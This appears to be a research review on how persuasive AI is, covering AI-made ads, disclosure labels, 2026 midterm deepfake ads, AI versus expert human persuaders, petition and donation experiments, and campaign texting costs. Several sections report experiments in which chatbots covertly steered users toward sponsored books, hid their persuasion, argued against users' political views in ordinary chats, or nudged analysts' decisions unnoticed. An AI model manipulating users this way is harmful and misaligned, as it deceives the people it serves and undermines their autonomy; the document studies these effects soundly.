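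Nobody told the public which images came from AI. People who rated the images thought that more than 45% of the AI ones were definitely or probably human-made. These AI images got more clicks than the human-made ones, but AI images that looked artificial did not. Very strong colours made people suspect AI, and large faces made them suspect it less. Exner and colleagues could not randomize how artificial an image looked, so the natural-looking images may have got more clicks because they were better pictures. Taboola also has an interest in the result. PPC Land's *AI ads perform as well as humans if they don't look AI-made* (2026) reports the company's own announcement of findings from more than 500 million views. That announcement is best treated as publicity until independent researchers confirm the findings.

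Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes a system that uses AI both to make images and to search for effective ones. It predicts which images will attract clicks and which the company will accept as fitting its brand, and improves its predictions as results come in. *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS, gives the results of an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. The system's images had a click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's images and 0.78% for AI images chosen only for their looks.

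The system therefore gained about three extra clicks per thousand views. Much of this gain probably came from learning what worked, since choosing AI images for their looks gained only about one. Eighteen months later, the system's images got 3.38% and the company's current human-designed campaign got 3.24%. The system's lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%, although the release presents this result as proof that the advantage lasts.

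Results for advertising text are also mixed. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer, one of which tested AI-written product titles in Google's shopping results. The products with these titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks. Clicks per view fell by only about 3%, so the titles lost clicks mainly because Google showed the advertisements less often.

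In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose between four advertisements written for particular personalities, two by a language model and two by people. The model's two received 51.1% of the choices. The human advertisement for open-minded people beat the model's by 5.6 points, while the model's advertisement for anxious people beat the human one by 7.9 points. The experiment is weak evidence about AI and human writers in general because it tested only one advertisement of each kind.

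### What a label does to clicks

According to NYU Stern's summary of another study, advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts, but using AI to modify human designs did not significantly increase clicks. Telling people that AI had made the advertisement cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* adds that this drop appeared in the field test, and that the study was partly a response to the labelling rules in the EU's AI Act. If both percentages apply to the same advertisement, a labelled AI version would get about 18% fewer clicks than a human-made one (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82).

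Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label hardly changed the effect of a message about public policy. Both results can be right, because participants in that study were paid to read the message whatever its label, whereas someone scrolling past an advertisement can ignore it. A label may make people less likely to look at a message without making its argument less convincing to those who read it.

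### Chatbots that sell

A chatbot that recommends products can favour a sponsor without showing anything that looks like an advertisement. In January and February 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books first, and the rest talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

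In one version, the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to take the sponsored book: openly in one, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label in another, and with instructions to hide what it was doing in the third. The last column of the table shows how well people detected the promotion, measured as the average share of the books they named as promoted that really were. Anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

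| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first therefore had little effect, and replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% with the neutral chatbot to 61.2%, an increase of 34.4 points. Since 73.2% of people would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book, the persuasion rate is 34.4 / 73.2, or 47%. The five models were about equally persuasive.

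Only 22.3% of the people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did usually named the right book, so the hard part was suspecting the chatbot at all. Hiding the persuasion made people less likely to notice it, but also reduced the chatbot's success by a third because it did not use some of its most useful techniques.

Salvi and colleagues compared how each chatbot described sponsored and other books. The openly persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books, and it praised nearly all the sponsored ones. But praise did not predict which conversations succeeded. The best predictors were caveats about the other books, such as a warning that the plot is slow, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to want them. The models rarely made things up. They chose these techniques during each conversation, so a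 reader who was easy to steer may have led the model to use more of them.

The label lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, and the standard errors imply an interval from about 12.5 points lower to 1 point higher. The researchers tested the labelled version two or three weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so the comparison is not strictly randomized. Still, even a fall of 12.5 points would have left nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. This result fits poorly with the idea that people resist a persuader once they know whose side it is on, as they did when a warning tied a chatbot to the opposing party. They may have resisted less here because a sponsored novel seemed harmless.

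The stakes were low. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, and only 30 to 39% kept it, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The rates did not differ significantly between versions, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. It seems at least as likely that most people didn't care much which book they got, and people with weak preferences are easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasive versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with 1.2 points in the search version.

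Participants in this experiment did not spend their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A person buying a laptop or a pension would have more reason to check. But the software picked the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote the ones that suited the customer.

### Video, images and voices

In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared video with text using 72 political video clips and 7,609 American participants, who either watched clips or read detailed transcripts of them. Those who watched were more likely to believe that the events shown had really happened, but video's advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites this result as a reason not to expect adding video to make AI much more persuasive.

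Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans a deepfake (a synthetic video of a real person) of a politician in an invented scandal. Over 40% believed it, but about as many believed the same story as text or audio. In a Dutch experiment with 278 people, Tom Dobber and colleagues altered a video so that a Christian Democrat politician appeared to joke about the crucifixion. Viewers rated him, but not his party, lower than a control group did. These experiments used technology from around 2020, and more realistic video may deceive more people. It is less clear that it would change more minds among those it deceives, since the text versions had no technical flaws to limit their effect.

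The advertising results for still images are more informative than anything from politics. Taboola's advertisers got about the same response from AI pictures as from human-made ones. A campaign can therefore save money on illustrations, but the result doesn't show whether a synthetic picture of a flooded town would change opinions about climate policy as much as a real photograph would. A viewer who suspects that the flood never happened may disregard the picture.

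There is little evidence on whether people find a spoken conversation with an AI more persuasive than a typed one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists speech among the questions for future research. Speech could be more persuasive because a voice can convey warmth and confidence that text lacks, or less persuasive because it is slower. In that paper's first experiment, AI replies averaged 294 words, which would take about two minutes to say at a normal pace. If a chatbot persuades by supplying many facts quickly, it would lose part of its advantage by speaking them aloud. Warm listening may not make up for this loss, because another experiment cited in the paper found that skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

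### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns first used synthetic images and video on a large scale in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted the advertisements it knew were made with help from AI. The first two rows of the table come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), and the last row combines CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* with NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

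| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Spending for Republicans | Advertisements with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | – | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 88% | 27% |
| Last weekend before the vote | close to 300 | over $187 million | over 90% | – |

The project found only about $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the increase at more than 3,000 times, though overlooking a single $50,000 advertisement in 2024 would have doubled that ratio. The 2026 total is an undercount, because the project relies on disclaimers, news reports and its own staff to spot AI, and no federal law requires campaigns to disclose it. The spending mostly reflects how widely campaigns showed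 the advertisements, which had become cheap to make. According to IBTimes UK, one producer said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now cost about $200,000.

Some of the advertisements were openly absurd. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, plotting with allies inside a Trojan horse. Others could pass for real, such as one of El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. El-Sayed and Talarico both won, and the Democrats won nationally.

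Strategists interviewed by NHPR thought the advertisements had done little. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, said they were often too absurd to connect with voters, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, couldn't recall one that had stayed with him. One voter remembered thinking that what he was watching was clearly fake, but he couldn't remember the details. Before the vote, a New York University centre suggested that such advertisements are better at raising money and mobilizing supporters than at changing votes, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). All of this is opinion rather than measured effect, including the finding, also reported by NHPR, that 61% of Americans worried about deepfakes affecting the election.

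### Why the result can't settle it

An election result doesn't show how a candidate would have done without AI advertisements. Suppose a candidate would have received 47% of the vote without them and received 48% with them. The advertisements added one percentage point, more than most campaign advertising does, but the candidate still lost. If the candidate had started from 50%, the same advertisements would have looked decisive.

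Comparing races doesn't solve the problem, because campaigns don't spend at random. They put money into close contests and sometimes into ones they are losing, so heavy spending can go with defeat even when it helps. In 2026 nearly all the AI money backed one party, in a year when polls already predicted that it would do badly. Paxton won his primary after a pro-Paxton advertisement used AI to show his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, then lost the general election to Talarico after more AI advertisements. Neither result shows what would have happened without the advertisements.

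A randomized experiment could provide the missing comparison, but it would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.7-point effect that Coppock and colleagues estimated for an average advertisement. That figure assumes an evenly split electorate, and it would be lower if researchers also knew how people had planned to vote before seeing the advertisement. Testing whether AI itself made a difference would also require a conventionally filmed version with the same message, because an experiment on the Bible video alone would mostly measure how voters react to being told that a candidate defaces Bibles.

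## 2026: AI against expert human persuaders, and effects on real actions

Comparing AI with human persuaders takes far fewer people than testing advertisements in an election, because researchers can randomly assign each participant to talk to an AI or a human. Until 2026, most of the human persuaders in these experiments were amateurs. After the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues could only predict that AI would beat elite persuaders too.

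### A draw with amateurs

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a paper from the German economic research institute ZEW, compared how well GPT-4o and ordinary people could moderate opinions on immigration. The experiment took place in August 2025 with Americans who leaned one way or the other on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. The goal was to move them towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale. GPT-4o talked with 287 of them. Another 283 talked with a participant from the opposite side, who earned a $1 bonus for changing their partner's opinion. The remaining 277 read a list of ten arguments, which GPT-4o and the human persuaders were also given.

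All three groups ended slightly closer to the middle, with no significant differences between them. The plain list did at least as well as either kind of conversation.

Some of this movement may not be due to persuasion. Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so imprecise answers alone would make the average drift towards it, and the experiment had no control group that received no arguments. The human persuaders themselves moved 0.12 points closer to the middle, although their partners had not been told to persuade them. Such drift should affect all three groups equally, so the draw is more reliable than the size of the changes.

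An earlier experiment in the same paper, about American support for Ukraine, did have a control group. GPT-4o moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than a neutral chatbot did. The effect was still detectable a month later, when Walter asked again in a survey designed to look unrelated. This makes it less likely that people were giving the answers they thought the researcher wanted. However, the neutral chatbot had instructions to strengthen people's existing opinions, which may have widened the difference between the two groups.

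In the immigration contest, GPT-4o could gain little from knowing more than its rivals, since everyone had the same ten arguments. The contest also tested a 2024 model against people with no particular skill at persuasion.

### Lay people, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much larger contest without either restriction. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations between 6,923 persuadees and either an AI or one of 295 human persuaders. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

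In the first three experiments, persuadees rated one of ten British policy positions before and after a typed conversation. Each position included a downside. One, for example, was that the UK should keep the monarchy even though this costs taxpayers money. The software randomly matched each persuadee with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something non-political. Conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human.

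The researchers recruited five groups of human persuaders. The table shows how many more points AI shifted people's attitudes than each group did, on a 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Recruited on Prolific | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through four rounds of an online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
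| Coached elite debaters | Also trained with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers; received the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

Cash bonuses of £1,000 gave the experts good reason to try hard, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. Experts could choose their issues and research them in advance. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations. After this preparation, the AI's lead over the debaters was only half a point smaller.

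The more skilled humans were more persuasive. AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average compared with the control chat, which implies a shift of about five points for the lay people and about nine for the coached debaters. Earlier experiments that compared AI with whoever was available therefore set the human standard much too low.

The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, probably because they normally work face to face. Only 19 canvassers took part, and a group that small could happen to be unusually good or bad at typed persuasion. The analysis therefore allowed for differences between individual persuaders as well as between the people they tried to persuade. The interval for AI's lead over the canvassers was 4.3 to 7.5 points.

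These groups don't represent the best persuaders alive. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes typical professionals from people at the peak of a field, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. The canvassers are typical professionals. World championship debaters are among the best in their field, but they specialise in winning over judges.

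In the first two experiments, persuadees matched with a human were somewhat more likely to leave before giving a final rating. AI was still more persuasive when the researchers made the assumptions about these dropouts that were least favourable to AI. Tiredness doesn't explain AI's advantage either, since the human persuaders did not get worse over a run of conversations.

### Slowing the AI down

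The chat software may have held the human persuaders back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. A campaigner who answers the same objection 50 times a day would normally paste in a good answer and adjust it. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed the persuaders compared with ordinary online work.

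They also tested how much AI's own speed and length mattered, by limiting some of the AI persuaders to what a debater could do. In the first experiment, debaters had averaged 51 words and 92 seconds per message, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words. The delay was easy to copy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

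Next target = (51 − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)

"Share collected" is the fraction of the planned conversations already finished. If 40% are finished and the model has averaged 60 words, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The shorter messages later offset the long ones at the start, so the average ends up near 51.

Under these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, whom it normally beat by 4.1 points. The limits therefore removed roughly a third of its persuasive effect.

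The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. If the limits didn't change the number of turns, the AI wrote just over a sixth as much text but made about a third as many claims, so its short messages contained more claims per word. Persuadees' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood, but they found the slower AI more human.

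The number of claims accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in persuasion across the groups of human and AI persuaders. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was less than 1.5 points in either direction and no longer statistically significant.

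### What the claim counts don't prove

The limits were randomized, so length and speed together affected how persuasive the AI was. With 51 words, a persuader has less room not only for facts but also to explain a point, concede something before disagreeing, or answer two objections at once. A 92-second wait also gives a paid participant time to lose interest. The researchers imposed both limits together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

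As in the British experiments of 2025, nobody randomized the number of claims, so anything else that AI does more of than humans could explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared among the human groups alone, which is some evidence against that explanation, but there were only a few human groups.

Walter found the opposite pattern. GPT-4o used a median of five arguments and the human persuaders three, but within the AI conversations each extra argument was associated with 0.1 points less change on the seven-point scale. He suggests that the extra arguments added little that was new and may have put people off. Alternatively, the chatbot may have made more arguments to people who were harder to persuade. The number of arguments also doesn't show how many facts a persuader gave, and repeating familiar points may not make anyone more persuasive. In both studies, however, people who reported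 learning more also showed larger changes.

A more decisive experiment would keep the AI's messages at their usual length and speed and vary only how many facts they contained. Another would give human debaters a library of prepared facts that they could insert with one click. If they then matched an unrestricted AI, the AI's advantage would come from access to information rather than any special skill in using it.

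In Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that if facts are what persuade people, that is good news about human reasonableness. This depends on whether the facts are true. In these experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A person who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes may also be responding partly to the number of claims.

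### Donating real money

People give up nothing when they change a rating, so the fourth experiment asked them to give away money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK, or with a chatbot about a neutral subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

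Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, or about 7p.

The AI had instructions to use one approach, giving concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. The people being persuaded still rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven approaches the researchers asked about, including helping people plan how to give and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. The AI may have used all seven, but higher scores on every question could also mean that people liked the conversation better and rated everything about it higher.

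The researchers point out that the stakes were very low. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much easier decision than giving £36.50, the average amount AppcoUK's past donors gave. The result may not apply to large or regular donations, or to voting. Doorstep fundraisers can also show a badge and stand in front of the donor, which they can't do in a text chat.

### Signing petitions

Two months before the expert study first appeared, some of the same researchers published *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which tested AI's effect on actions without comparing it with human persuaders. The study used 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each person had a short conversation with a model that tried to persuade them to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the treatment of pigs and the voting system. People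 counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form, and they could stop at any point.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the conversation raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. People also donated 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In a tedious task where each click earned the organisation money, they made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, but that effect depended largely on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, with 9,950 people and newer models, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 points.

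There was little correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes and how much it increased signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

Each data point in these correlations is a version of a chatbot, not a person, so people who came to support a petition may still have been more likely to sign it. The correlations are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate link between the two effects. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 has an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from about −0.6 to 0.8.

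The results for individual prompts are stronger evidence. In the first experiment, telling a model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but signing rose by about the same amount with both. In the second, the same approach was among the best for attitudes and the worst for signing:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
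|---|---|
| All strategies available, model chooses | 23.7 |
| Making a plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The same split appeared in how much people said they had learned, which correlated at 0.87 with attitude change across the versions in the first experiment but at −0.15 with signing.

Still, the worst strategy was more than two-thirds as effective as the best. Getting someone to talk to the chatbot at all seems to matter more than which strategy it uses.

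### Why both results can hold

The expert study links AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to the facts it supplies, but the petition study finds that giving people facts about an issue is a poor way to get them to act. Yet AI was also better than the canvassers at raising money.

Part of the explanation is that different people respond. In the petition study, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Suppose a prompt full of facts moves 200 opponents of a petition from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but none of them signs. Another prompt gets 100 firm supporters to sign, and their attitudes stay at 7. The first prompt does better in a survey, even though only the second adds signatures. Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting supporters to act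 mobilization. Similarly, in the Chinese trial of a vaccine chatbot, parents became no more willing to vaccinate but booked far more appointments.

The donation experiment also used a different type of fact. Partly because of the petition results, the researchers chose facts about what a donation achieves instead of reusing the prompt that had worked best on attitudes. Someone who already cares about child poverty may learn nothing useful from statistics on it, but may give after hearing what 50p can buy.

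The two studies also differ in that one compares AI with humans and the other compares prompts. A model can be better than a canvasser at both changing minds and raising money even if the best prompt differs between the two tasks. Neither study tested a model with the ordinary information prompt against canvassers on donations. In the petition study, that prompt had an effect about a fifth smaller than the others. If the same reduction applied to donations, which is uncertain, the AI would still have been well ahead of the canvassers.

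Attitude experiments may therefore favour a prompt that is a poor choice for collecting signatures, and they miss people who already agree and only need encouragement to act. Walter's study also shows that actions don't always follow attitudes. Participants could share $1 with someone who held the opposite view on immigration, and they gave 20 to 25 cents on average whether they had talked with GPT-4o, talked with a person or read the list. Without an untreated group, we can't tell whether all three affected giving or none did.

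### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* invited all its persuadees to answer again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. This appears to be the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
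| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

At the follow-up, about 15% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans' effect remained, and AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the 2025 study, conversations with GPT-4o kept 36 to 42% of their effect after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would be left after five months, so most of the fading probably happens early and a small part of the effect lasts. This comparison is rough because the models and issues differed. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and the people who responded after so long may not be typical of all participants.

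DebunkBot's effect, by contrast, had hardly changed after two months. Whether it would have survived ten is unknown.

Donors in the fourth experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation and chose again how much to give. There was no longer a detectable difference between those who had talked with a persuader and those who had not.

The fading of persuasive effects matters less for actions than for opinions. Save the Children kept the original donations, and a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. For a campaign, a conversation just before a vote or a request for money would be much more useful than the same conversation months earlier.

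All of these figures come from one conversation per issue with a stranger. People may return to the same chatbot every day, and the researchers leave to future work whether repeated conversations could sustain or increase the effect. They also note that AI's advantage may not extend to human persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. They don't know how often AI would replace another source of persuasion. If a voter would otherwise have heard the same case from a canvasser, AI adds only the difference between their effects, which was about a point and a half at the follow-up.

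## Late 2026: persuasion outside the experiment

In nearly all the chatbot experiments, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to get someone to start talking, or slip the arguments into a conversation the person is having for another reason. Joshua Kalla, whose earlier work showed how few voters American campaigns persuade, helped test the covert approach in 2026.

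### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes a field experiment with 3,160 people, which the researchers preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance. They randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally;
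- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, these shifts would be about 1 and 11 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

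If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for the covert effect is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.05 if the analysis adjusts for first ratings and these correlate at 0.8 with the final ones. The true effect could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but either way it would be far smaller than that of the open conversation.

The open conversation shifted opinion on this policy by 21 points, about as much as the best chatbots did in the Yale comparison of newer models. The weak covert result therefore can't be due to people being unwilling to change their minds on the subject.

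The tenfold gap may overstate the difference in real persuasion, however. After the open conversation, people could have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but this is unlikely with arguments they didn't notice. The effects of the covert arguments also had up to eight weeks to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

An effect of one percentage point, if real, would still be larger than American campaigns usually achieve late in a general election, though votes for candidates are harder to change than opinions on a single policy.

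### How often the subject came up

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. How far this conclusion extends to other subjects depends on how often people discussed the policy. The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the covert group, including anyone who never mentioned it:

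Average effect = share of users who raised the subject × effect on those users

If one user in ten raised it, the effect on those users was 0.34, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. If every user raised it, the effect on each was only 0.034, so covert arguing hardly works even on people who hear it.

In both cases, a covert persuader would have achieved little with this policy. But in the first case, it might achieve more with subjects that people often bring up themselves, such as their health or, in the week before an election, the candidates. People who use a chatbot mainly to write emails and fix spreadsheets probably give it few openings to argue about economic policy.

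The chatbot also tried to persuade people only when its topic came up. The owner of a popular chatbot could instead have it steer conversations towards a topic, or leave inconvenient facts out of its answers on related topics. Writing assistants that favoured one view have shifted users' opinions within a single session, and a chatbot that hid its sales pitch still steered people towards sponsored books.

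An Anthropic experiment suggests that covert influence is stronger when people have asked an AI to help with a decision. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, 50 professional analysts used the company's Claude Code agent to evaluate an advice programme at an invented farming cooperative. They had to choose between two defensible options on each of four questions, such as how to measure productivity. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, and nobody told the analysts. The agent was instructed to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence supported the other option.

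The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from the coin toss if the agent had no influence. Analysts who already had a view abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, but in only 6% when the agent agreed. Of the analysts, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% acknowledged borrowing them.

Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings, and few people are attached to a particular way of weighting farm data. The agent's influence on the final decision was also much less certain. 54% of analysts chose to expand the programme when the agent recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent advised against it. With 50 analysts, an 18-point gap could easily be due to chance. The results don't contradict Kalla's, since his chatbot rarely, if ever, had the advantage of a user who needed an answer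 about the policy.

### From three million texts to a few hundred votes

Campaigns that want to persuade openly have to find people willing to talk, and in the 2026 midterms some American campaigns tried to do so with AI-written text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that answer voters with campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democratic candidate who used the chatbots, called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres.

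Vector Political, a firm that provides such texting, reported sending over 3 million texts and having over 35,000 conversations. A conversation therefore followed about 1.2% of the texts, or one in 86. The number of voters it persuaded depends on four things:

Lasting converts = texts × share that lead to a conversation × share persuaded per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

The firm's figures supply only the first two, so the table takes the others from experiments. The first column assumes that a conversation persuades 2% of people and that a third of the effect remains after a month. The 2% is close to the 2.1 percentage points by which the pro-Harris chatbot raised her share of intended votes in 2024. The second column is for a policy question. It assumes that a conversation persuades 15% of people, in line with the Yale results, and that 40% of the effect lasts, which is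 within the range Hackenburg and colleagues found.

| | Well-known candidate | Policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Persuaded immediately | 700 | 5,250 |
| Still persuaded after a month | about 230 | 2,100 |
| Texts per lasting convert | about 13,000 | about 1,400 |

Even 700 votes would be spread across the races of every campaign that used the firm. The first column may well be too generous, because a text conversation can end after one or two replies. Many people who reply to a campaign already support it. David Rand also told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes" (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

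However, the calculation counts only changes of mind. If the people who reply are mostly supporters, the texts may bring in donations or get some of those supporters to vote, as the petition experiments suggest. Some people may also have received several texts, so the share of people who replied is probably higher than 1.2%.

The campaign's biggest weakness is getting replies, since only 1.2% of its texts start a conversation. Raising that share to 2.4% would double the number of converts, as would doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness. A better language model may improve persuasiveness more than the reply rate, because most people ignore the campaign before the model has written anything to them.

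### What it costs to reach a voter

Zhongren Chen of Yale University and colleagues had already accounted for exposure when estimating the risk. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes two experiments, the first with 5,150 people, that compared chatbots with other methods of political persuasion and measured attitudes both immediately and later. The researchers also examined how hard it is to get voters to engage with a political chatbot, and concluded that this difficulty greatly limits its effect for now.

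Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives their cost estimates. Including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a saving of between a quarter and a half, which would matter to any campaign manager but is much less than one might expect when the conversation itself costs almost nothing. The remaining cost comes mostly from getting people's attention:

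Cost per persuaded voter = cost of obtaining one conversation / share persuaded per conversation

For example, if it costs $3 in advertising to bring one voter to a chatbot, and the chatbot persuades 5% of those voters, each persuaded voter costs $60 in advertising, even if the chatbot is free to run.

By the same benchmark of $100 each, 700 persuaded voters would be worth $70,000, so AI texting would match traditional campaigning only if it cost no more than 2.3 cents per text, including the conversations. If the conversations were about the policy question in the table, the limit would be 17.5 cents.

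### Willingness to talk to a campaign's AI

People may also refuse to talk because they dislike the idea of a campaign using a machine to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine being contacted about a political issue they considered highly important. They randomized whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

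The researchers expected people to react badly to persuasion because it threatens their freedom to keep their own opinions, and to AI because a machine can't hold convictions or be held socially accountable for what it says. In both countries, people did find AI outreach less acceptable, more threatening to their autonomy and less beneficial than human outreach. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaign contact and thought worse of the organization behind it. An openly persuasive aim had similar effects.

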